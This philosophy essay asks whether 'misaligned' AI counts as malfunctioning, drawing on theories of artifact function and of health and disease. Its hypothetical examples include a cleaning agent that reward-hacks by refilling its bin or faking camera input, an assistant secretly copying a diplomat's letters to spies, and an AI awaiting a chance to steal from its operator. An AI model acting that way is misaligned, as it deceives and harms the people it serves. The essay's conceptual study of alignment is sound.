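An artifact most obviously gets its function from whoever made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard definition of an artifact as something people make intentionally, by modifying materials, for a purpose. Schroeder (2004), in *Functions From Regulation*, begins with the stapler on his desk. Somebody designed it to staple paper, so if it is loaded and won't staple, something is wrong with it. "Misaligned" is one of the words he lists for what might be wrong, presumably in the mechanical sense that two pieces of metal don't meet.

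Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, turns this idea into a definition. An event is a malfunction of an artifact if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The artifact fails to perform its intended function, and performing that function is physically possible.
2. This happens when a competent operator tries to use the artifact for that function, in the conditions its designers had in mind.

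An amulet that doesn't harm its owner's enemies isn't malfunctioning, because no amulet could harm them. A car that has run out of petrol isn't malfunctioning either, and neither is a computer that a two-year-old is trying to operate. But a badly designed product can malfunction even if the factory built it exactly to plan. Baker mentions the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a collision.

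Amie Thomasson also starts from makers' intentions. Koslicki's *Author-Intention-Based Accounts of Artifacts and Prototype Production* explains that, for Thomasson, an artifact of a given kind is essentially the product of a largely successful intention to make one. On this view, a maker who fails badly enough has made something else, rather than a defective artifact of that kind. If a company set out to build an AI assistant and got a program that only printed "yes", the program wouldn't be an assistant, so it couldn't be a malfunctioning one.

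Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas point out in *Produced to Use* that people describe many artifacts by their functions, as with "screwdriver". In their theory, designers produce a *use plan* along with the object, and the object's function is what it contributes to the plan. Franssen adds in *The normativity of artefacts* that a use plan covers the circumstances and skills the user needs. Being unable to measure the heat of an oven doesn't make a clinical thermometer faulty. If the instructions for Nadia's agent include checking its changes before a release, and she doesn't check them, she is partly responsible for the trouble.

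Ruth Millikan and Beth Preston explain function by history instead. On a selection theory, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them. Pumping blood explains why there are hearts, and pulling corks explains why factories keep making corkscrews. This theory and the intention theory disagree when people start buying a product for a use its inventor didn't intend. If manufacturers now make pipe cleaners mostly because children build models with them, then on the selection theory model-building has become a function of pipe cleaners. Millikan also allows that a new invention gets a function from its maker's intentions, so her view is closer to Baker's than it first appears.

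Robert Cummins defines a part's function without reference to intentions or history, as what the part contributes to some capacity of a larger system that we want to explain. This leaves little room for malfunction. A leaking boiler contributes to a house's capacity to grow mould, so if we want to explain the mould, leaking is the boiler's function. Millikan and others object that, on this theory, a broken part has merely changed its role. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) records Paul Davies's reply that historical theories explain malfunction no better.

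### Dysfunction, misfunction and software

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero divide malfunctions into two sorts. An object *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of things of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth, for example, usually starts the car but sometimes doesn't. An object *misfunctions* if it can do its job but also has a harmful side effect that it needn't have had. Their example is a camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the person holding it.

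Floridi and colleagues argue that it is better to treat not burning anyone as a limit on how a camera does its job than as part of its function, because the list of things a camera mustn't do has no end. Someone might object that a camera's function is to take pictures *without burning anyone*, which would make the overheating a dysfunction.

They don't count every harmful side effect as a misfunction. One model of oven misfunctioned by scorching the kitchen floor beneath it, because other ovens cook without scorching anything. Cars pollute the air, but an engine that burns petrol can't avoid polluting. They think that as clean vehicles become available at similar prices, people may come to see pollution as a misfunction too.

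Software, they argue, can't dysfunction at all:

1. An object dysfunctions only if it does worse than one can expect of objects of its type.
2. Every copy of a program carries out the same instructions.
3. So no copy does worse than the others, unless the fault lies in the hardware or in another program.

Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers, but types a plus sign. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7 instead of 12, but the mistake is the programmer's, because each copy adds correctly. A whole type of program can misfunction, but only by comparison with a similar type. For example, a word processor that restarts whenever someone switches from English to Hebrew and indents the text is misfunctioning if a comparable one could do the same without restarting.

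If this is right, no copy of Nadia's agent is dysfunctional, since all of them would have deleted the feature. But the adding program still doesn't do what its programmer wanted, and Baker could call that a malfunction caused by bad design. Floridi and colleagues themselves allow that a camera model that never took a picture might count as dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. Somebody could say the same of a coding agent compared with coding agents in general.

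Their account of programmers' errors also fits trained systems badly. Somebody typed the plus sign, but the cleaning agent learned to tip over its bin without anyone writing an instruction to do so.

### How training produces the wrong behaviour

The cleaning agent earns more points by reward hacking than by cleaning. In a room with 20 pieces of rubbish, an agent that cleans properly can get only 20 points, while one that keeps tipping the rubbish out and putting it back in the bin has 200 after filling the bin ten times.

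*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) reports that Pan and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ways a score can differ from what the engineers want. Each could affect a cleaning agent.

| Fault in the score | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The score includes the right things in the wrong proportions | It deducts too little for broken vases |
| Ontological misspecification | The score uses a different property to stand for the one that matters | It counts items entering the bin instead of judging how clean the room is |
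| Scope misspecification | The score measures the right thing over too small a range | It covers only the half of the room that a camera can see |

An agent might also tamper with the reward by altering the program that awards the points or by feeding it false information. A cleaning agent could do the latter by sticking a picture of a tidy room in front of the camera.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score has no flaws. The agent keeps the abilities it learned in training but pursues a different goal when its surroundings change. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully past it to the end.

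Something similar could happen to the cleaning agent. Suppose the engineers correct the score so that it rewards removing rubbish and penalises damage to the owner's belongings, but everything on the floor of every training room happens to be rubbish. The agent then goes to work in a nursery and throws away the toys on the floor. Unlike the agent that tips over its bin, this one would score very badly if its behaviour were still being scored.

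### The cases under each theory

On Baker's definition, both cleaning agents malfunction, because the engineers wanted a clean room with the toys still in it. This is true of the second agent only if they designed it for nurseries. If they designed it only for empty offices, putting it in a nursery is more like putting a clinical thermometer in an oven.

A selection theorist can disagree about the first agent. Training selected for refilling the bin, so the agent is performing its function well. That may sound perverse when the room is still filthy, but unlike Baker's verdict, it explains why more training of the same kind won't help because the training is already working.

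The toys are a harder case for a selection theorist. In every training room, removing rubbish and clearing the floor were the same thing and earned the same points. The agent malfunctions in the nursery if its function is removing rubbish, but works as it should if its function is clearing floors. Karen Neander's advice, as Floridi and colleagues report it, is to choose the lowest level of description that applies, which here is presumably clearing floors. But then the agent hasn't *mis*generalised. That word implies that there was a correct way to extend what the agent had learned, and while the engineers' intentions determine one, what happened in the training rooms may not.

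| | Designers' intentions | What training selected | Present causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that refills the bin | Malfunctions | Works | Contributes to a high score |
| Agent that throws away toys | Malfunctions | Depends on how one describes the selected behaviour | Contributes to an empty floor |
| Recommender | Works | Works | Contributes to advertising income, and to lost sleep |
| Record-keeper that won't lie | Malfunctions, if the developer wanted obedience | Works, if training happened to reward honesty | Contributes to the town's safety |

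A selection theorist who dislikes the verdict on the first agent can appeal to selection by the market instead of by training. Cleaning agents stay in production because they clean, since nobody will buy one that empties rubbish onto the carpet. The theorist would then agree with the engineers. But this reply doesn't work for a prototype, which has been trained but not yet put on sale.

The recommender performs its function on either theory, since its designers wanted clicks and training rewarded them. Critics would do better to call it a misfunction, since the lost sleep is a harmful side effect. They would then need to show that a comparable system could attract about as many clicks without keeping people awake. If people click most at three in the morning, the lost sleep may be a normal by-product of the system's function, like a car's exhaust, rather than a misfunction.

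### Training history or human intentions

Philosophers who ask what the internal states of AI systems represent have to choose between these theories, because many of them think that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. Several, including Goldstein and Levinstein, hold that training determines this function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, argues for relying on "deployment functions" instead. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if engineers trained it to predict the next word.

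One difficulty is that nobody has intentions about the parts of a neural network. Engineers don't design the parts one by one and often don't know what they do, so Hurshman (2024) concludes that the parts have no functions of this kind. The conference paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which survives in seawater because certain minerals in it form small plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these minerals, but forming plates was still the minerals' function because it contributed to what the Romans wanted the concrete for. By the same reasoning, a part of a network that stops making its contribution is malfunctioning, whereas on Cummins's theory it would only have taken on a different role.

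The paper's main argument is practical. Researchers look inside AI systems to find out how well the systems serve people's present purposes, and the paper claims that a system's history matters little for this. This is convincing for repairs, since an engineer deciding whether the cleaning agent needs fixing will compare its behavior with what its owners want. But to predict what it will do in a nursery, she needs to know what was on the floor during training.

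"Design, deploy or use" also covers people who want different things. A developer designs a chatbot to refuse requests for scam letters, and a fraudster uses it to write them. When the chatbot refuses, it works relative to the developer's purpose and malfunctions relative to the fraudster's. Toyoshima and Jansen's *Malfunctioning Artifacts* describes an existing distinction between design functions and use functions, which at least gives the two standards different names. But someone who says only that the chatbot is malfunctioning hasn't said whose purpose it fails to serve, just as someone who says only that it is "aligned" hasn't said with which principal.

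A related dispute concerns *instrumental goals*, such as acquiring resources, gaining power and staying switched on, which help with almost any other goal. Fourie argues that these goals "are not bugs" and that people should manage them instead of hoping to eliminate them, whereas researchers often treat them as failures to prevent. He borrows from Aristotle the idea of hypothetical necessity, meaning what has to be so *if* something is to serve a given end. Wood has no tendency of its own towards being slept on, but once a carpenter decides to make a bed, it has to be stable and roughly flat. Similarly, once a designer gives a system a long-term goal in a place where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary even though no one asked for it. Other unwanted goals arise by accident, when training, users and surroundings interact in ways nobody foresaw.

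He may be right that they will persist, but they could still be defects. The Pinto's fuel tank was defective even though it behaved as its design and the laws of physics required. Floridi and colleagues' account of misfunction gives Fourie better support, because it doesn't count unavoidable side effects, such as a petrol engine's pollution, as misfunctions. Resource-seeking is unavoidable in this sense if every useful system with a long-term goal will do it. Yet Fourie also suggests making it less necessary by shortening the period over which systems plan. If a system with a shorter planning period would be nearly as useful, the side effect is avoidable. That depends on how much usefulness the shorter period would sacrifice, which can't be determined from Aristotle's philosophy.

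### Whether "malfunction" is a value judgement

Franssen argues that calling something "malfunctioning" does more than state an ordinary fact, even once someone has said whose purposes or which history fixes its function. He adopts Jonathan Dancy's view that a normative claim concerns the difference that facts make to what someone should do, believe or want. On Franssen's account, calling something a malfunctioning drill means that its features give a person who wants a hole a reason not to drill with it. The reason needn't be decisive. If Jack finds that his gun has jammed just before he robs a bank, he may still manage by waving it around. The reason also applies only to the thing's proper use, since a burnt-out iron can still make a good paperweight.

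On the rival view, a speaker who calls something a malfunctioning drill says only that it falls short of the standard for drills. Whether anyone has a reason to care about that standard is a separate question. J. L. Mackie held the same view of the standards for awarding prizes at sheepdog trials.

A torture instrument that works badly is a useful test case. Suppose the thread on a thumbscrew, a small vice for crushing a prisoner's thumbs, has worn away, so that it slips before it can hurt anybody. The thumbscrew is malfunctioning. Does anyone have a reason not to use it?

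If any wish can give someone a reason, a torturer with a worn thumbscrew has a reason to fetch another, because he wants to cause pain and this one won't cause any. But Franssen (2014) writes in a later essay, *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly… and the Poor*, that nobody can have a reason to satisfy a need unless the need is itself reasonable. A need to crush thumbs presumably isn't. In that case nobody has a reason to use a working thumbscrew either, and everyone has a strong reason not to. Reasons then no longer distinguish the worn thumbscrew from the working one, although only the working one can cause pain.

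Franssen could go back to letting any wish count. He separates rational grounds from moral grounds, so he might say that the torturer has a rational reason to choose the working thumbscrew and a moral reason to use neither. That is coherent, but this rational reason seems to be little more than the fact that the worn thumbscrew won't do what the torturer wants, and someone can state that fact while hoping the torturer never learns it.

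The 2014 essay also distinguishes *poor* artifacts, such as a saw that cuts badly, from *bad* ones, whose design is morally wrong. Franssen concedes that an instrument of torture could hardly be bad if its design were so hopeless that nobody could hurt anyone with it, and if people found kinder uses for it. He adds that most theories wouldn't class it as an instrument of torture at all, because its designer's intention wasn't successful enough. The worn thumbscrew used to work, so it is a real thumbscrew, but it is now a poor one, which everyone except the torturer welcomes.

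The test favours the standard-relative view, because "The thumbscrew is malfunctioning, thank God" is a natural thing to say. Calling the thumbscrew malfunctioning evaluates it in a limited respect, as bad at its job, but doesn't imply that anyone ought to want the job done. It also gives no one a reason to mend the thumbscrew without a further, normative premise.

Baker might object that malfunction is entirely normative, because there is normativity wherever error is possible. But she admits that she has no theory of normativity, and her comparisons suggest that the kind involved here is modest. She groups functions with debts and driving licences, which couldn't exist if nobody believed or intended anything. An accountant can establish that a man owes £500 without judging whether he should have borrowed it.

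Some claims of malfunction do require an evaluation. Floridi and colleagues reject Franssen's formula because pollution also gives people a reason not to drive, and a car that pollutes isn't malfunctioning. But their own definition still requires a misfunctioning object to have a side effect that gives someone a reason not to use it, and they don't specify whose reasons count. The recommender's users have a reason to avoid a system that makes them lose sleep. The company that profits from it may have none, unless it ought to care about its users. So anyone who calls the recommender a misfunction has to judge which side effects matter, which isn't necessary for saying that the bin-tipping agent fails to clean rooms as its engineers intended.

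The word "properly" may also convey approval. Floridi and colleagues discuss a type of pen that writes badly because it is badly designed. They won't say that the individual pens dysfunction, since each writes as well as expected for its type, but they are reluctant to say that the pens function properly, because that would convey approval.

### Where misalignment and malfunction come apart

If engineers built a system to try to do what Nadia wants, and it is trying to do something else, it isn't doing what they designed it for. On the intention theory, its misalignment is a malfunction. Researchers may usually have this situation in mind, which would explain why "misaligned" so easily sounds like "faulty".

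But a system can be misaligned with someone and still work exactly as its builders intended. Suppose an intelligence service builds a translation assistant and arranges for a foreign diplomat to buy it. The assistant translates his letters well but secretly sends copies to the service, because its overriding aim is to serve its makers. It is badly misaligned with the diplomat, but it is not malfunctioning.

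A system can also be broken without being misaligned. A cleaning robot with a jammed wheel may still try to reach the rubbish. A coding agent that loses half its instructions to a disk error may still try to find out what Nadia wanted. Christiano's losing chess program is another example, if its function is to win. Someone who treated all of these systems as misaligned would look for a wrong aim instead of the actual fault, such as the jammed wheel.

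Toyoshima and Jansen describe a distinction, from Jansen's earlier work, between *having* a malfunction and *malfunctioning*. A car with a fuel-soaked spark plug has a malfunction even while it sits in the garage, because it wouldn't start if someone tried. It is malfunctioning only when someone tries to start it and it fails. Similarly, an AI system that would steal from its operator if it controlled her accounts has a malfunction, even if it has never had access to them and has behaved well so far. "Misaligned" usually describes what a system is disposed to do, so being misaligned is more like having a malfunction than malfunctioning, and a record of good behavior is only limited evidence against misalignment.

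Testers who apply the same distinction still have to decide which situations count. A car that can't move because it is chained to a block of concrete isn't malfunctioning, because pulling concrete blocks isn't a car's function. Suppose a chatbot keeps its operator's secrets in ordinary conversation but reveals them after a stranger has spent a week tricking it. If its designers meant it to withstand such an attack, it is malfunctioning. If they never considered one, it may be more like the chained car. In both cases, it may have been trying to protect the secrets throughout.

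A malfunction can even make a system aligned. Suppose a botched update to the diplomat's assistant destroys its aim of serving its makers, and from then on it tries only to translate his letters as he wishes. The assistant is now malfunctioning, and it is aligned with him for the first time.

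## Theories of health as a model for defining alignment

A doctor who tells a patient that her heart is healthy is reporting a finding and also giving her good news. "Healthy" therefore raises the same question as "aligned", whether the word describes or evaluates, and philosophers of medicine have argued about it for half a century. *Naturalists* hold that "healthy" and "diseased" describe biological facts, while *normativists* hold that calling a condition a disease partly means judging it to be bad. Both sides have an advantage over people who define alignment because they largely agree on which conditions are diseases and can test their definitions on thousands of them.

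### Boorse's biostatistical theory

Christopher Boorse is the best-known naturalist. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, argues that health is the absence of disease and that biologists can identify diseases without making value judgements. His *biostatistical theory* has four steps:

1. Choose a *reference class*, the group with which to compare the patient. It should be an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls aged seven to nine.
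2. Identify the normal functions of each part of the body. A part's normal function is the contribution it typically makes, in members of that class, to their survival and reproduction.
3. A member of the class is healthy if every part is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

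Suppose a woman of 40 has a pancreas that makes almost no insulin. In women her age, the pancreas typically makes enough to control blood sugar, which helps keep them alive. Hers is far less efficient, so she has a disease, even if daily injections keep her well. A long-distance runner's unusually powerful heart is healthy, because the theory requires only that an organ be at least as efficient as is typical. Boorse admits that the cutoff for how far below average an organ must fall to count as diseased is a matter of convention, though he thinks the exact line seldom matters.

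On this theory, a disease needn't be bad for the person who has it. Cowpox is a disease, although it could save someone's life in a smallpox epidemic. Being short isn't a disease, although it may spoil a person's life more than a minor allergy does. Haemophilia is a disease because human blood typically clots, but the inability to regrow a lost leg isn't, because human legs don't typically grow back. Boorse adds that calling a condition a disease doesn't imply that anyone should treat it.

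Conditions that everybody has are a problem for Boorse. If polluted air irritates everyone's lungs, irritated lungs are typical, so by the four steps they are healthy. He suggests also counting a limit on some ability as a disease if something in the environment caused it.

### Normativist theories and harmful dysfunction

Engelhardt argues in *The concepts of health and disease* that these concepts are used both to describe a person's condition and to judge it good or bad. He also thought that doctors list conditions as diseases for quite different reasons. Rabies is unpleasant and fatal, shingles is painful, and vitiligo, a loss of pigment in patches of skin, merely looks wrong to some people. Boorse replies that all of these involve a dysfunction. Even in vitiligo, the skin has lost a pigment whose function is to absorb ultraviolet light.

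This explains well why the conditions are on the same list, but it doesn't show that the word "disease" is neutral. Doctors could apply the word to all dysfunctions and nothing else, and still be judging a condition to be bad whenever they used it.

Other normativists define health and disease differently. Lennart Nordenfelt says that someone is healthy if, in standard circumstances, she is able to achieve her vital goals, which are the ones she must achieve to be at least minimally happy. Rachel Cooper says that a disease is a condition that is bad to have, that makes the person who has it unlucky, and that medicine could potentially treat. Under her definition, needing to sleep is inconvenient but isn't a disease, because nobody could reasonably have hoped to do without sleep. Poverty isn't a disease either, although it is bad and often unlucky, because medicine can't treat it.

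Jerome Wakefield combines the two approaches. As Lemoine (2013) explains in *Defining disease beyond conceptual analysis*, Wakefield counts a condition as a mental disorder if and only if it is harmful and results from a biological dysfunction. A dysfunction occurs when something in the person fails to produce the effect for which evolution selected it. Whether there is a dysfunction is a scientific question, but whether the condition is harmful is a value judgement. Wakefield (2014) defends this account against Boorse's.

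Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, answers that medicine recognises many harmless diseases. About a tenth of the population may have a fungal infection of the foot at any time, and many of them don't know it. Dermatology textbooks call the infection athlete's foot whether or not it itches. Emphysema can progress for years before anybody notices. If these conditions are diseases from the start, a disease doesn't have to be doing harm.

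### Homosexuality and the choice of reference class

Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. The classification was a mistake, and a theory of health should preferably explain why.

Under Boorse's theory, homosexuality counts as a disease. Homosexual men have fewer children than is typical for men of their age, so by his four steps something is reducing a normal function. In *What is it to be healthy?*, Kingma (2007) reports that Boorse accepts this conclusion but insists that it doesn't make homosexuality bad or give anybody a reason to treat it. Boorse's position is consistent, but most people will see it as a reason to doubt the theory.

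Some normativists have trouble with the case too. If a disease is whatever a society disvalues in the relevant way, then homosexuality was a disease in 1950, and psychiatrists in 1973 were only catching up with a change in values, not correcting an error. Wakefield's account is open to the same objection. According to Boorse, Wakefield uses it to make sense of the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer's defence of the 1973 decision. On this reading, homosexuality is harmless by "evolving social values" whether or not it involves a dysfunction. By the values of 1950, it was presumably harmful. Cooper can say that psychiatrists were wrong all along, because being homosexual was never bad in itself and other people's hostility made it hard to live with, but she has to make a value judgement to say so.

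Elselijn Kingma uses the case to argue that Boorse has made a value judgement as well, in the first of his four steps. If a doctor compared a heavy drinker's liver only with those of other heavy drinkers, it would be typical of that class and so count as healthy. Boorse must exclude such classes, but he can't do so on the grounds that heavy drinkers have diseased livers, because he is using reference classes to define disease.

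Boorse describes a proper reference class as "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". Kingma argues that none of these words distinguishes proper reference classes from others. If "natural" means common, short-sighted people are a more natural class than queen bees. People with Down's syndrome resemble one another in many ways, so uniformity doesn't exclude them. If "design" means genetic makeup, it doesn't distinguish having Down's syndrome from being male, because both are genetic.

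She then imagines a rival theory, the XST, which is like Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. On the XST, doctors compare homosexual men with one another, and homosexuality is healthy. Whether homosexuality is a disease therefore depends on which theory is right, and Kingma argues that no biological fact determines which one is. She concludes that the choice of reference classes is evaluative and may reflect ideas about what sexual attraction ought to be like.

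Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, tries to rescue Boorse's theory with a rule for choosing reference classes. The features that members of a class share mustn't reduce their chances of survival and reproduction below the average for the species. That would exclude heavy drinkers as a class. Kingma (2012), in a reply also called *A note on being healthy*, points out that in nearly all societies men die at a higher rate than women at every age, so the rule seems to exclude men too.

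Drawing on Boorse's earlier work, Kingma anticipates his reply that choosing what to study doesn't make the thing studied evaluative. Someone who builds a house of wood instead of concrete makes an evaluative choice, but "wood" and "concrete" are still descriptive words. Boorse has since added that he is analysing a concept doctors already use. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, quotes him as saying that rival "candidate concepts" like the XST "exist only in the minds of philosophers".

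Binney shows that they also exist in hospitals. Bones become less dense with age, and by the World Health Organization's definition someone has osteoporosis if her bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for *young* adults. Doctors therefore compare a woman of 80 with women of about 25 or 30, and they compare old men with young women too. They do this to predict who will break a bone, since a comparison with other people of 80 would make a high risk of fracture look normal. Boorse had already noticed the problem of old women, and suggested that old age might not be a separate stage of human life. Even if he is right, that can't explain why doctors compare old men with young women.

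Binney's evidence shows that doctors sometimes choose a reference class for a purpose, but it doesn't follow that their results are evaluative. A radiologist who reports that a man's bones are 2.7 standard deviations less dense than the average young woman's is describing his bones, and a colleague who thinks the comparison is silly can still agree that the report is true. Kingma accepts something like this, since she allows that Boorse's theory is value-free once someone has fixed the reference classes. *Health as a Secondary Property* goes further. It agrees with her that nothing objective favours Boorse's classes over ones based on postcode or hair colour, but still denies that disease is value-laden.

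Even so, her objection succeeds in the case that people care about. Psychiatrists in 1973 weren't arguing about how many children homosexual men have. Learning that homosexuality reduces fertility compared with all men, but not compared with other homosexual men, would not have helped settle their dispute.

Boorse's appeal to existing usage is also limited here, because psychiatrists no longer use "disorder" as his theory predicts. He replies that if Wakefield's account fits psychiatry but not the rest of medicine, that casts doubt on whether psychiatry is a medical specialty. He may be right, but in giving this reply he is choosing whose usage counts.

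### Three definitions of alignment

Each of these theories suggests a definition of alignment. Boorse, Cooper and Wakefield were writing about medicine, so the definitions below are adaptations that none of them has endorsed.

The counterpart of Boorse's theory defines alignment as conformity to a target. Someone first specifies the target, including whose wants or instructions it comes from, which situations it covers and how much departure from it is acceptable. A system is aligned if it is disposed to pursue the target in those situations at least as consistently as the specification requires, and misaligned if its aims make it less consistent than that. Christiano's definition is roughly the special case in which the target is whatever the operator wants.

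**Having the aims that people have reason to want.** Adapted to AI, Cooper's theory counts a system as misaligned if it is bad that the system has its aims, and people could reasonably have hoped for better from a system of that kind. Judging whether it is bad involves considering everybody the system affects. A cleaning robot with a jammed wheel isn't misaligned on this definition, because nothing is wrong with its aims.

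Under a definition of alignment modelled on Wakefield's theory, a system is misaligned if and only if it departs from the specified target and the departure is harmful. An investigator could use the system's logs to establish that it departed from the target, but would have to make a value judgement to call the departure harmful.

The table applies all three to the four cases, assuming that the target is what the operator or the designers wanted.

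| Case | Conformity | Reasons | Harmful departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's system | Aligned | Misaligned | Not misaligned, because it doesn't depart from the target |
| Record-keeper that won't lie | Misaligned | Aligned | Not misaligned, unless the manager's trouble with the law counts as harm |
| Recommender | Aligned | Misaligned | Not misaligned, because it doesn't depart from the target |
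| Cleaning agent that refills its bin | Misaligned | Misaligned | Not misaligned, unless wasted effort counts as harm |

The first two definitions agree only about the cleaning agent. Someone who prefers conformity can use Boorse's examples to make the disagreement less shocking. The record-keeper is like cowpox, a defect that happens to protect people from something worse. The recommender is like shortness, which can make people unhappy without being a defect. Boorse also distinguishes having a disease from needing treatment. Similarly, an inspector could report that the record-keeper is misaligned with the manager and recommend that nobody repair it.

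The hybrid definition gives the worst results, though it looks like a sensible compromise. In its simplest form, it doesn't count any of the four systems as misaligned, not even the cleaning agent. The agent has plainly gone wrong but hasn't hurt anybody, like a case of athlete's foot that doesn't itch. A system secretly waiting for a chance to steal money from its operator is more like early emphysema, and under this definition it would become misaligned only when it took the money.

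One repair is to count departures that are *likely* to cause harm. This covers the thief but not the cleaning agent. Engineers want to know about harmless misalignment because the same training method might produce a harmful system next time. The hybrid might still suit an office that records accidents, because such an office can't investigate every agent that tips over a bin in a simulation.

### Kingma's objection in the case of alignment

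Conformity is the only one of the three definitions that might be purely descriptive, and Kingma's objection applies to it almost unchanged, with the choice of principal replacing the choice of reference class. Two definitions of alignment could be identical except that one takes the target from the system's operator and the other from everyone who lives with the results. The record-keeper is misaligned under the first definition and aligned under the second, and no fact about the record-keeper determines which definition to use.

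Boorse's remark about wood and concrete is a fair reply for any claim that specifies its principal, just as measuring longitude from Greenwich doesn't imply that Greenwich is better than other places. His other reply, that he is only analysing a concept that experts already share, is much less convincing for AI. Boorse could check his theory against the American Medical Association's list of diseases, which had thousands of entries. AI researchers have no comparable list and disagree about clear, simple cases such as the dictator's system. The rival definitions of alignment also already have supporters, unlike the XST, which is a philosopher's invention.

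The diagnosis of osteoporosis suggests a more practical way to choose a principal. Doctors compare old men's bone density with young women's because the comparison helps to predict fractures, and people who assess AI systems could likewise choose the principal that helps them predict what matters to them. A foreign government that fears the dictator would compare his system's aims with his own, and residents who rely on the record-keeper's figures would compare its aims with their interest in accurate figures. Neither has to say which principal deserves to be served, though both have to decide what is worth predicting, as does anyone who measures anything.

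Values can also enter through the choice of which situations the target covers. Boorse requires organs to work on *typical occasions*, and Lemoine describes Kingma's later argument that this causes trouble. A liver that fails after a paracetamol overdose is doing what livers typically do after an overdose, so it is working normally if doctors compare it with other livers in the same situation. Similarly, someone has to decide whether a chatbot's target covers a stranger who spends a week tricking it into revealing secrets. If a developer leaves out every situation in which its chatbot does badly, it can truthfully call the chatbot aligned.

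### Where the comparison fails

Boorse gets his standard from biology. Billions of humans have organs that work in much the same way from one generation to the next. An AI system doesn't belong to a species. Copies of a model are identical, so comparing them reveals nothing, and different models may have little in common. Developers also replace models within months.

A tester could still compare one chatbot with all the others on the market, but what is typical of chatbots is a poor guide to what is aligned. If most chatbots flatter their users, then one that flatters is typical and would pass a statistical standard. Boorse faces the same problem with universal diseases, but his solution doesn't work for chatbots. He can blame polluted air for damaging lungs that would otherwise have worked properly, because lungs have a nature apart from the pollution. A chatbot's tendency to flatter comes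 from its training, as does nearly all of its other behavior, so it has no separate nature that the training could have damaged.

The conformity definition avoids averages by using a target that people set and can change. If the cleaning agent's engineers announced that they had only wanted points, the agent would become aligned without any change in its behaviour. By contrast, a hospital's announcement could not make a patient's pancreas produce insulin. Großmann's advice to fix the target beforehand prevents this sort of cheating, but designers also change targets for good reasons. If a developer decides in March that its models should refuse to write scam letters, a model it trained in February to obey every request becomes misaligned.

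Medicine has some of this problem too. Binney quotes a complaint that when the World Health Organization's study group took young women as its standard in 1994, it instantly gave many older women "abnormal bones". Yet their risk of breaking a hip was the same as the day before, and the function of bones is to bear weight, whatever a committee decides. The cleaning agent has no function that would stay the same if its designers changed their minds, except perhaps on theories that base its function on its training instead of their intentions.

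Misalignment also differs from disease in whom it harms. A disease is usually bad for the person who has it, so a doctor judging whether a condition is harmful knows whose life to consider. A misaligned AI system normally harms others, and a change that helps one person may hurt another. The record-keeper's honesty, for example, protected the town and harmed the manager. Definitions that mention harm or reasons therefore need a view about how to weigh people's interests against one another, which Cooper and Wakefield mostly didn't need.

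Farm animals are a closer comparison, because people keep them for a purpose. Boorse says that what a healthy hen is like "is a biological fact; it is not an economic one". A healthy hen may lay fewer eggs than the farmer wants. An AI system has no comparable biological fact, separate from what people want from it. Naturalism could therefore be true of "healthy" and still leave open whose wishes, or which standard, "aligned" refers to.

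### Choosing a useful definition

After decades of counterexamples, some philosophers of medicine have concluded that their colleagues were using the wrong method. Schwartz (2014), in *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory*, doubts that "disease" has a precise meaning for philosophers to discover. He recommends what he calls *philosophical explication*, the method that the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and W. V. O. Quine used for troublesome words. It involves working out why an unclear word is useful and then proposing a clearer definition that serves the same purpose.

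If Boorse is reporting how doctors use "disease", any well-established disease that his theory leaves out is evidence against it. If he is proposing how they should use the word, we should expect some differences, since nobody would propose a new definition if the old usage were satisfactory. Two definitions may also both be worth keeping because they are useful for different things. Schwartz recognises that an argument over a proposed definition is normative, because people have to say what they want the word for.

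Maël Lemoine agrees that counterexamples can't settle the dispute between naturalists and normativists, but he doesn't think stipulation is the answer. Two definitions can fit all the agreed cases and still give the word different meanings, much as "featherless biped" and "rational animal" might both pick out human beings. If the definitions differ over a disputed case, a philosopher who uses that case as a counterexample is assuming that his own side is right about it. Lemoine would rather find out whether medical science can produce a single, consistent account of what diseases are. Epilepsy once seemed to have a supernatural cause, and doctors now understand it as a dysfunction in the brain. People still think of it as a misfortune, but they no longer need that judgement to say what it is. Lemoine leaves open whether disease in general could also be defined without such a judgement.

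His criticism applies well to the table of verdicts. Someone who rejects the conformity definition because it classifies the dictator's system as aligned has already decided that the system isn't aligned, which is the point in dispute. The record-keeper and the recommender are no better as evidence. The cleaning agent is an exception, and it counts against the hybrid definition because people on all sides call it misaligned.

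If Lemoine's remedy worked for AI, researchers might find that reward hacking, flattery and attempts to gain power share a mechanism inside a model. They could then define misalignment by that mechanism, as doctors define many diseases, without referring to what people want. That seems unlikely for now, because the same internal process might make one system serve the diplomat who bought it and another serve the spies who built it. The second system would be misaligned with the diplomat only because it has a different principal.

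Schwartz's approach needs no such discovery. Engineers who want to know whether training worked could adopt the conformity definition, name the target, and publish it before testing. A city deciding whether to buy a system has to consider the people who will live with it, so it might prefer the definition in terms of reasons. To prevent confusion, the engineers could say that a system "conforms to the published target" and the city could say that it "has aims that residents have reason to want", instead of calling it "aligned".

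As with Greenwich, the reasons for choosing a definition needn't become part of the term's meaning. A regulator might choose the conformity definition because it is easy to check and makes companies accountable, and the resulting reports could still be purely descriptive.

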